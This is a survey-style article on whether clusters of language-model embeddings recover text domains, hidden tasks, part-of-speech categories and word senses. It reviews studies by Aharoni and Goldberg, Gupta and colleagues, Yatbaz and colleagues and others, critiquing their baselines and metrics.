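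They tested the prediction on the 10,000 sentences described earlier, from film subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, EU law, the Koran and software texts (IT). For each of seven language models, they fitted the Gaussian mixtures both to the full averaged vectors and to versions compressed to 50 dimensions with PCA, and measured purity against the sources. As a static baseline, they averaged word2vec vectors in the same way. The results are purities in per cent:

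| Model | PCA, k = 5 | PCA, k = 10 | PCA, k = 15 | No PCA, k = 5 | No PCA, k = 10 | No PCA, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 53.65 | 68.14 | 73.44 | 45.93 | 65.80 | 76.26 |
| BERT-base | 87.66 | 88.02 | 88.37 | 85.74 | 85.08 | 86.37 |
| BERT-large | 85.64 | 87.61 | 89.07 | 68.56 | 86.53 | 86.99 |
| DistilBERT | 83.68 | 86.31 | 87.53 | 79.00 | 86.42 | 88.14 |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.05 | 86.39 | 86.51 | 70.21 | 80.35 | 81.49 |
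| RoBERTa-large | 80.61 | 89.04 | 89.94 | 69.88 | 81.07 | 85.91 |
| GPT-2 | 70.30 | 84.76 | 82.56 | 37.82 | 39.02 | 41.45 |
| XLNet | 55.72 | 68.17 | 72.65 | 30.36 | 32.96 | 48.55 |

BERT-base did best with five clusters and RoBERTa-large with fifteen. The ranking of the encoders at k = 5 is uncertain, because the scores of BERT-large and DistilBERT varied by 6 to 7 points over five runs from different starting points. But all the BERT and RoBERTa models beat GPT-2 and XLNet in every column. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that the BERT and RoBERTa models did better because they use the whole sentence to compute each token's vector, while GPT-2 and XLNet use only earlier context. They did not test this, and the models also differ in size and training text.

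Purity is a lenient score, but the paper includes the full table of counts for one run of BERT-base at k = 5, so readers can compute stricter ones. The columns are clusters, named after their most common source:

| Source | IT | Koran | Subtitles | Medical | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 1,927 | 0 | 55 | 16 | 2 |
| Koran | 4 | 1,767 | 225 | 0 | 4 |
| Subtitles | 47 | 21 | 1,918 | 9 | 5 |
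| Medical | 340 | 0 | 82 | 1,413 | 165 |
| Law | 206 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1,726 |

These counts give an ARI of 0.72, an AMI of 0.73 (normalised by the arithmetic mean), and BCubed precision and recall of 0.78 and 0.79. The match is less close than one might expect from the 88% figure, but still far closer than chance would produce with 10,000 sentences. It also varies by domain, with the IT cluster holding 96% of the IT sentences and the medical cluster only 71% of the medical ones.

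### The random baseline and the topic model

The paper's figures for chance cannot be right. Its random baseline has a purity of 15.08% at k = 5, 16.77% at k = 10 and 17.78% at k = 15. But with five sources, the most common source in a cluster makes up at least a fifth of it, so purity cannot fall below 20% no matter how the sentences are assigned. Unequal sample sizes would only raise this minimum. Random assignment of these 10,000 sentences should give about 21% at k = 5 and 22% at k = 15.

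The only description of the baseline is that it assigns each sentence to a cluster uniformly at random, which does not explain the lower numbers. They must come from a different calculation or an error. If there is an error, it does not seem to affect the language model results, since the table of counts has 8,751 of 10,000 sentences in the matching cluster, close to the reported average of 87.66%.

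The other baseline, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), is a classic topic model that groups texts by the words they share. It reached 24.31% at k = 5, which is about three points above chance rather than the apparent nine. Aharoni and Goldberg note that LDA learned only from the 10,000 sentences, while the language models had already learned from large amounts of other text, so its low score doesn't show that word counts are useless for finding domains.

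Word2vec is the more informative comparison. The average of a sentence's static vectors depends only on which words occur in it and how often. These averages reached 46% with five clusters and 76% with fifteen. Chance accounts for only about one point of that rise, so vocabulary alone can separate much of the text by source when there are enough clusters. The language models have their greatest advantage at k = 5. Differences between sources seem to be among the largest differences in BERT-base's embeddings, while in averaged word2vec vectors other differences are of similar size.

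### What compression changes

Without PCA, GPT-2's purity at k = 5 is 37.82% and word2vec's is 45.93%, so GPT-2 appears to separate the sources less well. When PCA is applied to the embeddings from the same two models, GPT-2's purity is 70.30%, 17 points higher than word2vec's with PCA.

One possible reason is the number of parameters in the mixture. If each cluster has an unrestricted covariance matrix, compressing the vectors from 768 numbers to 50 reduces the matrix from 295,296 separate entries to 1,275, which can be estimated far more reliably from about 2,000 sentences per cluster. This cannot be the only reason, because BERT-base, DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base all have vectors of 768 numbers but lose about 2, 5 and 9 points respectively without PCA at k = 5. GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which may make them harder to cluster. Aharoni and Goldberg conclude only that the models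 encode the information very differently.

PCA cannot add information, so whatever separates the sources in GPT-2's compressed vectors was already in the full vectors, even though the mixture model did not separate them there. A low clustering score can therefore reflect the clustering method as much as the language model. The paper reports results for both the full and the compressed vectors. Reporting only the version with the higher purity would have meant using the source labels to choose between them.

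### The misplaced sentences

The 1,249 sentences outside their source's main cluster average 11.6 tokens, compared with 20.5 in the whole sample. A short sentence offers fewer clues, and the average over its tokens depends more on each word.

Many of the misplacements make sense. A subtitle about a high priest went to the Koran cluster. A subtitle about the International Criminal Court and a medical document's sentence about a European Commission regulation both went to the law cluster, and a legal phrase about viruses went to the medical cluster. Aharoni and Goldberg take such cases as evidence that the source is a poor definition of domain. They may be right, but their reasoning needs an independent check, because if a match with the source counts as success and a sensible mismatch counts against the source label, hardly any result can count against the clusters. The paper also gives only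 selected examples and doesn't report what share of the 1,249 misplaced sentences are sensible mismatches. To estimate that share, people who know neither the source nor the cluster would have to label a sample of the misplaced sentences by content.

Other misplacements relate to the form of the sentence. Of the 372 sentences from other domains in the subtitles cluster, 61% contain a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. One example is "What is Avonex?", from a medical document. Subtitles cover many subjects but consist mostly of conversation, so this cluster probably reflects a conversational style more than a topic.

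The IT cluster contains even more misplaced sentences, 597, and Aharoni and Goldberg count numbers in 340 of them. They don't report how many sentences in the whole sample contain numbers, and legal and medical texts are full of numbers anyway. (The table of counts also gives 340 as the number of medical sentences in the IT cluster, so the count of numbers may be a copying slip.) But another part of their paper supports the idea that these sentences are in the cluster for reasons other than their subject. They trained a separate translation model on each source and tested it on all five, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. On legal text, the medical model scored 18.3 and the IT model 9.6, although both were trained on similar amounts of data (248,099 and 222,927 sentence pairs). By that measure, law is much closer to medicine than to IT, yet 206 legal sentences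 are in the IT cluster and only 58 in the medical one. The comparison is rough, because the BLEU scores cover all sentences and the misplaced ones are mostly short. Still, it suggests that many of them were misplaced because of features like numbers and length.

### Sentences and whole documents

In *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021) found a clearer case of clustering by length. They used k-means to group sentences from four sources (European Parliament speeches, medical documents, subtitles and EU law) into four clusters. They compared XLM-R, a language model that covers 100 languages, with translation models they had trained on the same sources without domain labels. In both kinds of model, one cluster contained extremely short sentences, averaging about four tokens.

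When they averaged the sentence vectors of each document and clustered the documents, the agreement rose sharply. These are purities in per cent on test data:

| Vectors | English sentences | English documents | German sentences | German documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 50.07 | 70.14 | 48.60 | 95.23 |
| Translation model | 70.70 | 99.10 | 72.28 | 99.78 |

Del and colleagues offer two explanations. Averaging over a document may cancel shallow features such as sentence length, leaving topic. Or it may give a more reliable estimate of the words typical of each source, many of which do not appear in a given sentence. The results fit both explanations. However, the translation model's clusters matched the sources slightly better after one pass through the training data than after sixty, which favours the explanation based on vocabulary. Del and colleagues suggest that the model learns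 word statistics early and later shifts towards more abstract features.

XLM-R's score of about 50% for sentences is also a reason not to treat BERT's 88% as typical of language models. The minimum for four equal sources is 25%, and three of the four sources are of the same kinds as in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and clustering algorithms, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The translation models' advantage is not a fair measure of what translation training contributes, because those models had been trained on the same sources that the clusters should recover. Del and colleagues also picked the layers after seeing which ones matched the sources best.

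### Topic and format

In all these experiments, each source has its own subject, style and layout. EU laws are about regulation, but they also have numbered articles and long formal sentences. If the clusters separate laws from subtitles, any of these differences could be the cause. To separate their effects, a researcher needs texts in which subject and form vary independently, such as medical advice in research papers, forum posts and news reports.

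Web pages come close to this. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled 200 billion tokens of web pages by both topic and format, using 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and two small classifiers trained on its labels annotated the rest. The topic and format labels were nearly independent, with an NMI of 0.10. Wettig and colleagues then ran k-means with 24 clusters on embeddings of the same pages.

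The clusters had an NMI of about 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format. With 576 clusters, the values changed by at most 0.03. NMI has no correction for chance, but with so many pages chance adds almost nothing. Because the topic labels themselves have an NMI of 0.10 with format, the clusters seem to carry only a little information about format beyond what the topic implies. This is the best evidence so far that clusters of text embeddings mainly follow subject matter. It also shows that they can miss much of a property such as format, which people readily recognise and for which Wettig and colleagues could train a classifier.

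This result may not hold for the averaged vectors of an ordinary language model like BERT. The embeddings come from gte-base-en-v1.5, which was trained to give related texts similar vectors, and such training probably favours topic. The label classifiers also started from this model, so their labels may lean towards distinctions it already makes. That applies to both topic and format, however, so it would not easily explain a gap this large.

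Format categories were about as useful as topics for choosing training data, even though the k-means clusters barely reflected format. Wettig and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on different mixtures of the pages and averaged their accuracy over nine tests. Models trained on the unchanged mixture scored 51.6%. Adjusting the shares of the k-means clusters raised this to 53.2%, adjusting formats to 53.4%, and adjusting topics to 53.7%. Adjusting topics and formats together gave 54.6%.

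Developers already use clusters as domains. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) starts from about 1,000 k-means clusters of document embeddings, removes low-quality clusters, merges neighbouring ones, and treats the rest as domains whose shares in the training data can be adjusted. If these clusters resemble those of Wettig and colleagues, adjusting their shares changes the mix of topics much more than the mix of formats.

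*GEM* (2026), which proposes another way to group training data without labels, reports that its clusters are about as coherent in topic as the topic categories of Wettig and colleagues. The format categories scored lower on both coherence measures. But topic coherence usually measures whether a group's typical words tend to occur together, so it favors grouping by subject and cannot show whether clusters also capture format.

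### Tasks with hidden identities

Natural text makes it hard to rule out vocabulary as the cause of a cluster. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, avoided this problem by inventing a language in which the surface text is a poor predictor of the category. They created 50 tasks, each a list of five pairs of input and output symbols. Every training example consists of an instruction, an input and the correct output. The instructions are strings of symbols generated by up to six patterns per task, so two instructions for the same task can look quite different. Many tasks use the same inputs but require different outputs.

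Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer decoder from scratch to predict the next symbol in these sequences. To predict the right output, the model must infer the task from the instruction, because no label identifies it. They took the vector at the input symbol, just before the model predicts the output, and clustered these vectors with k-means. At layer 0 this vector contains nothing about the instruction, so it serves as a useful baseline.

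As training went on, the clusters in the later layers matched the tasks more closely, while the baseline barely changed. The researchers also included hard examples, made by replacing one symbol of an instruction and assigning the result to a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. In English, this would be like changing "initial" to "secondary" in an instruction to return the initial letter of a list. On a set containing these examples and their originals, the clusters reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9. The model therefore separated most near-identical instructions when their tasks differed and grouped dissimilar instructions when they shared a task, which similarity of wording cannot explain.

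The clusters also formed gradually, starting while the model still got almost every answer wrong. Wu and Varshney think that the model first learns to recognise the tasks and then to solve them. The order of events fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because they didn't interfere with the clusters to see whether learning would suffer.

The evaluation sets were small, with 180 training examples and 315 new ones. Wu and Varshney used t-SNE, which compresses vectors while keeping near neighbours together, only where it improved the clustering scores. Those scores measure how well the clusters match the hidden tasks, so the task labels influenced whether they clustered the original or compressed vectors. This may have inflated the final scores, but it probably does not explain the improvement during training or the difference from layer 0.

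Wu and Varshney then looked for the same effect in five existing models from the LLaMA and GPT-J families, using instructions in ordinary English. The tasks fell into three groups: translation, grammar and word forms, and factual knowledge. The ARI between the clusters and these groups ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, measured at the layer with the best F1 score for each model. Vocabulary may again explain the clusters, because half of the translation tasks have foreign words as inputs and nearly all translation instructions have to mention translation or a language. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence that a transformer can form clusters around a category that the wording does not reveal, but it used a small model trained on a task that requires that category.

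## Clustering word tokens across the vocabulary: part of speech

Wu and Varshney invented their language, so they could hide a category from the surface text. Natural language also hides categories, since the spelling of many English words doesn't determine their part of speech. "Offer" is a noun in "the offer" and a verb in "they offer". To test whether a model's vectors reflect such differences, researchers take one vector for every token in a corpus, cluster all the vectors together, and compare the clusters with linguists' part-of-speech tags.

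Most English experiments use the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, which has about 1.17 million tokens, 49,206 different word forms and 45 tags. The tags are finer than the categories of school grammar, with separate tags for singular and plural nouns, several verb forms and different punctuation marks.

### Part-of-speech induction

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to sort words into grammatical categories from untagged text, a task called part-of-speech induction. They wanted to help with languages that lack labelled corpora and to model how children learn categories. Brown clustering, from 1992, puts each word form in a single class and searches for the classes that best predict the text, assuming that each word's class depends on the class of the word before it.

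Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) compared seven systems in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* and found that newer ones were often no better than older ones. Brown clustering took about ten minutes and beat three later systems that ran for four to ten hours.

The field usually reports many-to-one accuracy (purity), computed with as many clusters as tags. On the Wall Street Journal corpus, a single cluster scores 14% and a supervised tagger scores 98%. Brown clustering's score rises to almost 85% when it uses 200 clusters. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues recommended V-measure because it changed less with the number of clusters, but many-to-one accuracy remained so common that *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023) still uses it for most comparisons.

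It was not obvious that contextual embeddings would help with this task. *Unsupervised POS Induction with Word Embeddings* (2015) added static embeddings to two older induction models and improved their results in eight languages. However, embeddings trained on a word's close neighbours worked better than those trained on a wider context. BERT's vectors draw on the whole sentence, so they also carry much information that has little to do with a word's tag.

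### Learning a space and its clusters together

The main study of contextual embeddings and part of speech is by Gupta and colleagues (AAAI 2022). They tested English BERT and multilingual BERT, which is trained on many languages, and averaged each token's vectors over all layers. K-means did not work well enough, and they suspected that the vectors had too many dimensions. K-means sums squared differences over all 768 dimensions, so differences in topic or word identity can outweigh a difference between nouns and verbs that affects only a few directions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

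Their own method, SyntDEC, adapts an existing technique called deep embedded clustering, which learns a smaller space and the clusters together. It starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector $x_i$ to 75 numbers, $z_i$, and tries to reconstruct $x_i$ from them. K-means on the compressed vectors supplies the first cluster centres $\mu_j$. The method then computes how strongly each token belongs to each cluster:

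$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{j'}(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_{j'}\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

From these values it derives a sharper target:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{q_{ij}^2/n_j}{\sum_{j'}q_{ij'}^2/n_{j'}},\qquad n_j=\sum_i q_{ij}$$

A token that belongs 70% to one cluster and 30% to another of equal size gets a target of about 84% and 16%. Dividing by $n_j$ keeps large clusters from absorbing their neighbours. Training then adjusts both the compression and the centres to bring $q$ closer to $p$. With this objective alone, all tokens easily ended up at the same point, so Gupta and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in the loss:

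$$L=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+5\sum_i\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert^2$$

where $x'_i$ is the reconstruction. In one variant, the network reconstructs a token's vector from the vectors of its immediate neighbours, to emphasise local context.

### Results by method, model and language

On the 45 tags, multilingual BERT gave these results, in per cent:

| Method | Many-to-one accuracy | V-measure |
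|---|---|---|
| K-means | 72.4 | not reported |
| Autoencoder, then clustering | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| SyntDEC | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| SyntDEC with embeddings of word endings | 79.5 | 73.9 |

K-means was only about 5 points behind SyntDEC and well ahead of Brown clustering, which scored 65.6%. SyntDEC did slightly worse than the best systems built for the task, including one by He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick that reached 80.8% in 2018. SyntDEC improved on k-means mostly in nouns, numerals and personal pronouns, and it still confused the different verb forms.

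English BERT scored lower than multilingual BERT even on English. It reached 69.1% with k-means and 72.7% with SyntDEC, or 74.4% when the network reconstructed each token from its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues call these figures "oracle" results, presumably because they used the tags to select them. This selection probably makes little difference, since SyntDEC's oracle result with multilingual BERT is 77.8%, almost the same as the 77.6% above.

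They also tested ten languages with a simpler set of 12 tags. In one experiment they learned the clusters separately for each language, and in another they learned them on English and applied them to the rest:

| Language | Clusters learned on that language | Clusters learned on English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| German | 81.5 | 71.9 |
| Swedish | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Spanish | 78.9 | 75.7 |
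| French | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Portuguese | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Italian | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| Korean | 69.7 | 67.5 |
| Indonesian | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Japanese | 84.7 | 80.3 |
| Mean | 75.7 | 73.9 |

The best earlier system averaged 71.4%. In Gupta and colleagues' own comparison, an older system outscored SyntDEC on French, 71.9% to 70.7%, although they claim the best results in every language.

In the phrase experiment, which used human-annotated phrase boundaries, the choice of vector mattered far more than the clustering algorithm. When Gupta and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in a phrase, SyntDEC reached an F1 score of 40.8%, hardly better than k-means at 39.9%. When they joined the vectors of the first and last words instead, it reached 64.0%. Many-to-one accuracy was 79.6%, but V-measure was only 44.5%, probably because a few labels, such as noun phrase, cover most of the phrases.

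### Layers, and the comparison with a trained probe

Gupta and colleagues also ran SyntDEC on single layers. These are many-to-one accuracies for the 45 tags, again oracle results:

| Layer | Multilingual BERT | English BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 72.6 |
| 6 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| 9 | 73.9 | 73.0 |
| 11 | 74.5 | 61.5 |
| 12 | 71.9 | 67.2 |

Multilingual BERT's advantage is about 6 points at layer 0, where the vectors contain no information about the surrounding words, and about 5 points between the two models' best layers. The advantage therefore seems to come from how the models represent word forms. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary is shared among many languages, so it splits more English words into pieces, which may help by exposing endings such as "-ing", but the study doesn't test this. Small differences between layers mean little, because two sets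 of runs on the same layer-0 vectors gave 66.9% and 69.6%.

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained a supervised probe, a small neural network. They gave each method layer 0 first and then added the higher layers one at a time. From the scores they computed an "expected layer", the average layer number weighted by how much each added layer improved the score. It was 1.7 and 1.8 for the probe on the two models, but 3.6 and 5.2 for SyntDEC. When they tested each layer separately, the probe's score also stayed high in the upper layers, while the clusters became worse. English BERT's clusters at layer 11 matched the tags barely better than those at layer 0.

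These results fit the distinction between a category that a classifier can decode and one that organises the vectors. In the upper layers of English BERT, a probe can still find the part of speech, but other differences seem to dominate the distances between vectors. However, the probe is scored by F1 and the clusters by many-to-one accuracy, which Gupta and colleagues say are not directly comparable. A supervised probe can also learn each word's usual tag from layer 0, which leaves little for later layers to add. The low expected layer for part of speech therefore doesn't show that the model computes it early.

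### The model's geometry or a new one

SyntDEC uses no tags in training, but it learns 57,600 weights to compress each vector from 768 numbers to 75, and a linear probe for 45 tags needs fewer. The second stage also pulls tokens towards the nearest centres, so it would make the clusters more compact even if the original vectors formed a single cloud. The neat groups in the paper's plots of SyntDEC vectors are therefore weak evidence that BERT's own vectors form such groups.

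SyntDEC's compression, like PCA, cannot add information, but this is a limited defence because a supervised probe also only selects information that is already there. SyntDEC differs from a supervised probe in that it has to find the tags without labels, so it is best understood as an unsupervised probe. Its success shows that the categories are prominent enough for a general compression method to recover them. This is a stronger result than decodability, but a weaker one than finding the categories among the main groups of the original vectors.

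On this reading, the k-means score is the better evidence about BERT's geometry. For the 45 tags, it supports most of the conclusion, since the learned space adds only 5 points. The learned space matters more for the 12 English tags, where k-means reached 54.4% and SyntDEC 65.9% when each cluster had to match a different tag. The extra features for word endings are not evidence about BERT's geometry, because they come from a different model, fastText.

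The tags also had some influence on SyntDEC's design, because Gupta and colleagues chose its settings on the English 45-tag task. They used the same settings everywhere else, so the results for the other nine languages are cleaner evidence than the English ones, although the number of clusters still came from the tags. Running the method on an untrained BERT, or replacing the autoencoder with PCA, would show how much of the score comes from the learned space alone, but the paper reports neither.

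### Clusters of identical words

The main objection to all these scores is that many words nearly always have the same tag. Yatbaz, Sert and Yuret (2014), in *Unsupervised Instance-Based Part of Speech Induction Using Probable Substitutes*, report that 93.69% of Penn Treebank tokens carry the most frequent tag of their word. If each word form had its own cluster, many-to-one accuracy would also be 93.69%, far higher than any induction system's, even though the clusters would not group words by grammatical category.

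Word identity can explain much of the match between clusters and part-of-speech tags, but not all of it, because with 45 clusters, most have to combine different words. The 100 most frequent word forms make up 48% of the corpus, and some tags, such as those for the comma and "to", cover little more than a single form. A method that only recognises such tokens already gets a large share of the corpus right.

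Layer 0, where the model has not yet used any context, gives a rough measure of this effect. SyntDEC already reaches 66.9% there with multilingual BERT, compared with 79.2% at the best layer.

Context could produce even the remaining 12 points without separating the noun "offer" from the verb, by making the vectors of different nouns more alike, so that "committee" and "board" end up in the same cluster more often. A system that assigns each word form to only one cluster could in principle reach 93.69%, so we can't tell from an overall accuracy of 79% whether the clusters distinguish different uses of a word. The earlier word-based system of Yatbaz and colleagues, which never makes this distinction, reached 80.2%.

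### Ambiguous words

A more informative test uses only words that have several tags. "Offer" occurs 538 times in the corpus, 399 times as a singular noun and 139 times as a verb. Tagging every occurrence as a noun would be right 74% of the time (Yatbaz and colleagues print the error rate as 36%, apparently a slip for 26%). Clusters must be right more than 74% of the time on "offer" to show that the vectors separate its uses.

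Yatbaz and colleagues measure ambiguity with the perplexity of a word's tags,

$$GP(w)=2^{-\sum_t p_w(t)\log_2 p_w(t)},$$

where $p_w(t)$ is the share of the word's occurrences with tag $t$. A word that always has the same tag scores 1, and a word with two equally common tags scores 2. "Offer" scores 2.04, because its verb uses fall under two tags. Words with a perplexity of exactly 1 account for 46% of the tokens, and words above 1.5 for only 15%, so errors on ambiguous words have little effect on the total.

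They then built a system that clusters individual occurrences of words. It used a simple language model based on sequences of four words to find likely substitutes for each token, such as "chairman" for "director". It joined the word's vector to the average vector of its substitutes and clustered the results with k-means. Overall accuracy was 79.5%, not significantly different from the word-based system's 80.2%, but the new system was up to 70% better on highly ambiguous words. Two clusterings can therefore have almost the same overall score but differ greatly in whether they separate a word's uses.

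Gupta and colleagues report no separate results for ambiguous words, which leaves the most important part of their question open. Berger examines it more directly with a visual tool that shows, for each cluster in BERT, what share of every word's occurrences falls in it. In an example from layer 9, he selected words that a cluster of nouns shared with other clusters, and found many that can be either nouns or adjectives. One of the three students who tried the tool noticed that words spread over more clusters in later layers. These are only illustrations, but the shares are easy to compute for a whole corpus and would show how far clusters follow word identity.

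### New words

Using words that the model has never seen also rules out word identity. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, taught BERT-large pairs of invented words, each from one sentence. In "A w1 needs two people", w1 must be a noun, and in "She w2 at the group", w2 must be a verb. They changed only the two words' static vectors and kept the rest of the model fixed. Then they tested whether the model gave the right word the higher probability in new sentences, where guessing would be correct half the time.

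| Categories | Accuracy in per cent |
|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1 |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3 |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1 |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7 |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2 |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3 |

The model had never seen these words before, so it could not have relied on their usual tags. However, learning took an average of 51 passes over the two sentences, while people can often infer a word's category from one exposure. Kim and Smolensky point out that success is necessary for abstraction but not sufficient, since the new word might have become similar to just one familiar noun. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) questions this contrast between abstraction and similarity to examples, arguing that abstract categories may arise from stored examples. The experiment tests the model's predictions and doesn't show whether nouns and verbs form the main groups among its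 vectors.

Adverbs, which were in the three weakest pairs, were also a problem for the unsupervised tagger in *CLIMB* (2023). The tagger did not use contextual embeddings, and it produced no cluster that the researchers could identify as adverbs. The difficulty may come partly from the category itself, because "very", "not" and "quickly" occur in quite different positions.

The closest clustering counterpart to the invented words is Gupta and colleagues' test of English clusters on Japanese. The clusters reached 80.3%, although the two languages share few written forms apart from numbers, names and some punctuation. Clusters of identical words would not transfer so well, so this is probably the best evidence in their paper that the clusters capture something more general than vocabulary. However, multilingual BERT may give translations similar vectors, in which case clusters based on meaning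 would also transfer.

A simpler safeguard is to limit how often each word occurs in the sample. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) does this in its part-of-speech analysis of speech models. It uses 50 word forms for each of four categories, with three recordings of each form, and no form appears in both the training and the test data. Grouping identical words would then produce only sets of three, while each category contains 150 items. Researchers could easily apply the same design to text.

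### Decoder models

There seem to be no comparable part-of-speech clustering results from 2025 or 2026 for decoder models trained on text, although a study may have been overlooked. The scores above come from BERT models and older induction systems, so they don't show how vectors are arranged in current models.

Decoders could well give different results, because they compute a word's vector without using the words after it. When "offer" opens a sentence, for example, its vector is the same whether it turns out to be a noun or a verb. GPT-2's poor domain clusters without PCA also suggest that plain k-means might miss grammatical categories in a decoder even where they are easy to decode. A useful first study would report results for every layer, compare compressed with uncompressed vectors, and score ambiguous words separately against their most frequent tags.

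## Clustering the occurrences of one word: word sense

Researchers who cluster a whole vocabulary have to show that their clusters are more than collections of identical words. This problem mostly disappears when every vector comes from the same word, because then only the context can separate the occurrences. Marques and colleagues stress that this does not depend on any particular list of senses.

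Many studies group words by lemma, or dictionary form, so they count "go" and "went" as the same word even though their static vectors differ. A verb's occurrences could therefore cluster by tense.

Two occurrences of "bank" with the same meaning can still differ in the topic of the text, their grammatical role or their position in the sentence, and clusters could reflect any of these differences. Clustering the occurrences of a single word rules out word identity as an explanation, but only a comparison with sense labels can show that the clusters follow meaning. Most studies take these labels from SemCor, a corpus in which people marked words with their senses in the lexical database WordNet.

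Papers on word sense offer three easily confused kinds of evidence: two-dimensional plots, classifiers that use labelled examples, and clusters computed without sense labels. Only the clusters directly test whether the vectors group by sense.

### Plots of "bank" and "die"

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, plotted the occurrences of "bank" in Senseval-3, a benchmark with sense labels. The occurrences covered six senses, including the financial institution, the bank building and the sloping land beside a river. The researchers computed a vector for each occurrence with BERT-large and two older models, ELMo and Flair, then used t-SNE to reduce the vectors to two dimensions. In the Flair plot, most senses were scattered throughout. ELMo separated the major senses slightly, and only BERT produced some clearly separate groups.

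Coenen and colleagues built a tool that finds 1,000 sentences containing a given word in the introductions of Wikipedia articles. It plots the word's BERT-base vectors with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. For "die", the plot had three well-separated groups, each for a different meaning of the word. Within one of them, the sentences ran roughly in order of how many people died.

These plots are useful for finding hypotheses, but they are weak evidence. Both t-SNE and UMAP can distort larger distances and split one continuous cloud of points into several groups. Marques and colleagues therefore measure separation on the full vectors and use plots only as illustrations. The plot of "die" has no sense labels. Coenen and colleagues named the groups themselves and do not report how many sentences ended up in the wrong one. Plots of a few striking words also show little about the rest of the vocabulary.

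### Classifiers that use sense labels

Wiedemann and colleagues also measured how well the vectors distinguish senses. For each test occurrence, they found the closest vector among labelled occurrences of the same word and copied its label. These are F1 scores in per cent on two benchmarks that supply many labelled examples per word:

| Method | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 54.79 | 58.95 |
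| Flair | 65.27 | 68.75 |
| ELMo | 67.57 | 70.70 |
| BERT-large | 76.10 | 78.62 |

BERT did best here too. Flair's vectors for "bank" formed hardly any visible groups, yet Flair beat always choosing the most frequent sense by about 10 points on the same benchmark. A nearest-neighbour classifier is correct whenever the closest labelled example has the right sense, so it can succeed even if a sense is scattered over many small pockets that a clustering algorithm would not group together.

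BERT fell well short of the best specialised systems of the time on two other benchmarks, for which the labelled examples had to come from different corpora. On the benchmark with coarser senses, it scored 81.1%, compared with 70.9% for always choosing the most frequent sense and 90.6% for the best system. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that when there are few examples per sense, other similarities between two sentences are more likely to determine which vectors are closest. In one case, the classifier confused a grass bank with a river bank because both sentences had a military setting. Clustering relies on the same distances, without labels to correct them.

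Coenen and colleagues used the stricter classifier described earlier, which assigns each occurrence to the sense whose average, or centroid, is nearest. They computed the centroids from SemCor and tested them on other labelled texts. For words without training examples, the classifier chose the most common sense. With BERT embeddings, it reached an F1 score of 71.1%, compared with 64.8% for always choosing the most common sense. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using the same method with ELMo, so BERT led by only one point on this test despite its much clearer plot.

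A centroid has to represent all occurrences of its sense, so it is no longer enough for them to form scattered pockets. But two senses can have different centroids and still overlap heavily, leaving no gap between them for a clustering algorithm to detect.

Coenen and colleagues then used sense labels to learn a linear map that brings vectors of the same sense closer together. After the map had compressed BERT's vectors from 768 numbers to 128, the classifier was still right 71.2% of the time. They conclude that sense may occupy a small part of the space. If so, most of the distance between two occurrences of a word reflects something other than sense. However, the classifier was right 69.6% of the time with a random map to 128 numbers, so compressing the vectors this much loses little accuracy even without sense labels. The learned map has a clearer advantage at 16 numbers, with 65.3% against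 61.0% for a random map.

With a trained probe, the margin over the baseline can be much larger. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020), Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan trained a separate linear classifier for each of 401 words from SemCor. The average F1 score was 0.757, compared with 0.441 for always guessing the most frequent sense. They left out senses with fewer than ten occurrences, which makes the task easier than classifying every occurrence in a corpus.

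### Related and unrelated meanings

Some words have unrelated meanings, like "match", which can mean a game or a stick for lighting a fire. Linguists call this homonymy. In polysemy, which is more common, the meanings are related, as when "school" refers to a building or to the institution inside it. The relation often follows a regular pattern. For example, "chicken" and "lamb" can both refer to an animal or to its meat.

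Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, studied 28 nouns with regular shifts in meaning. They wrote two short sentences for each sense, with the noun as the subject. For example, "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" is about an organisation, and "The newspaper got wet from the rain" is about an object. They had to exclude GPT-2 because it uses only the preceding words to compute a word's vector. All their sentences begin with "The" and the noun, so the noun's vector would be the same in every sentence.

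They asked people how similar the noun's meaning was in two sentences and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of BERT-large's vectors:

| Pair of occurrences | People | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.84 |
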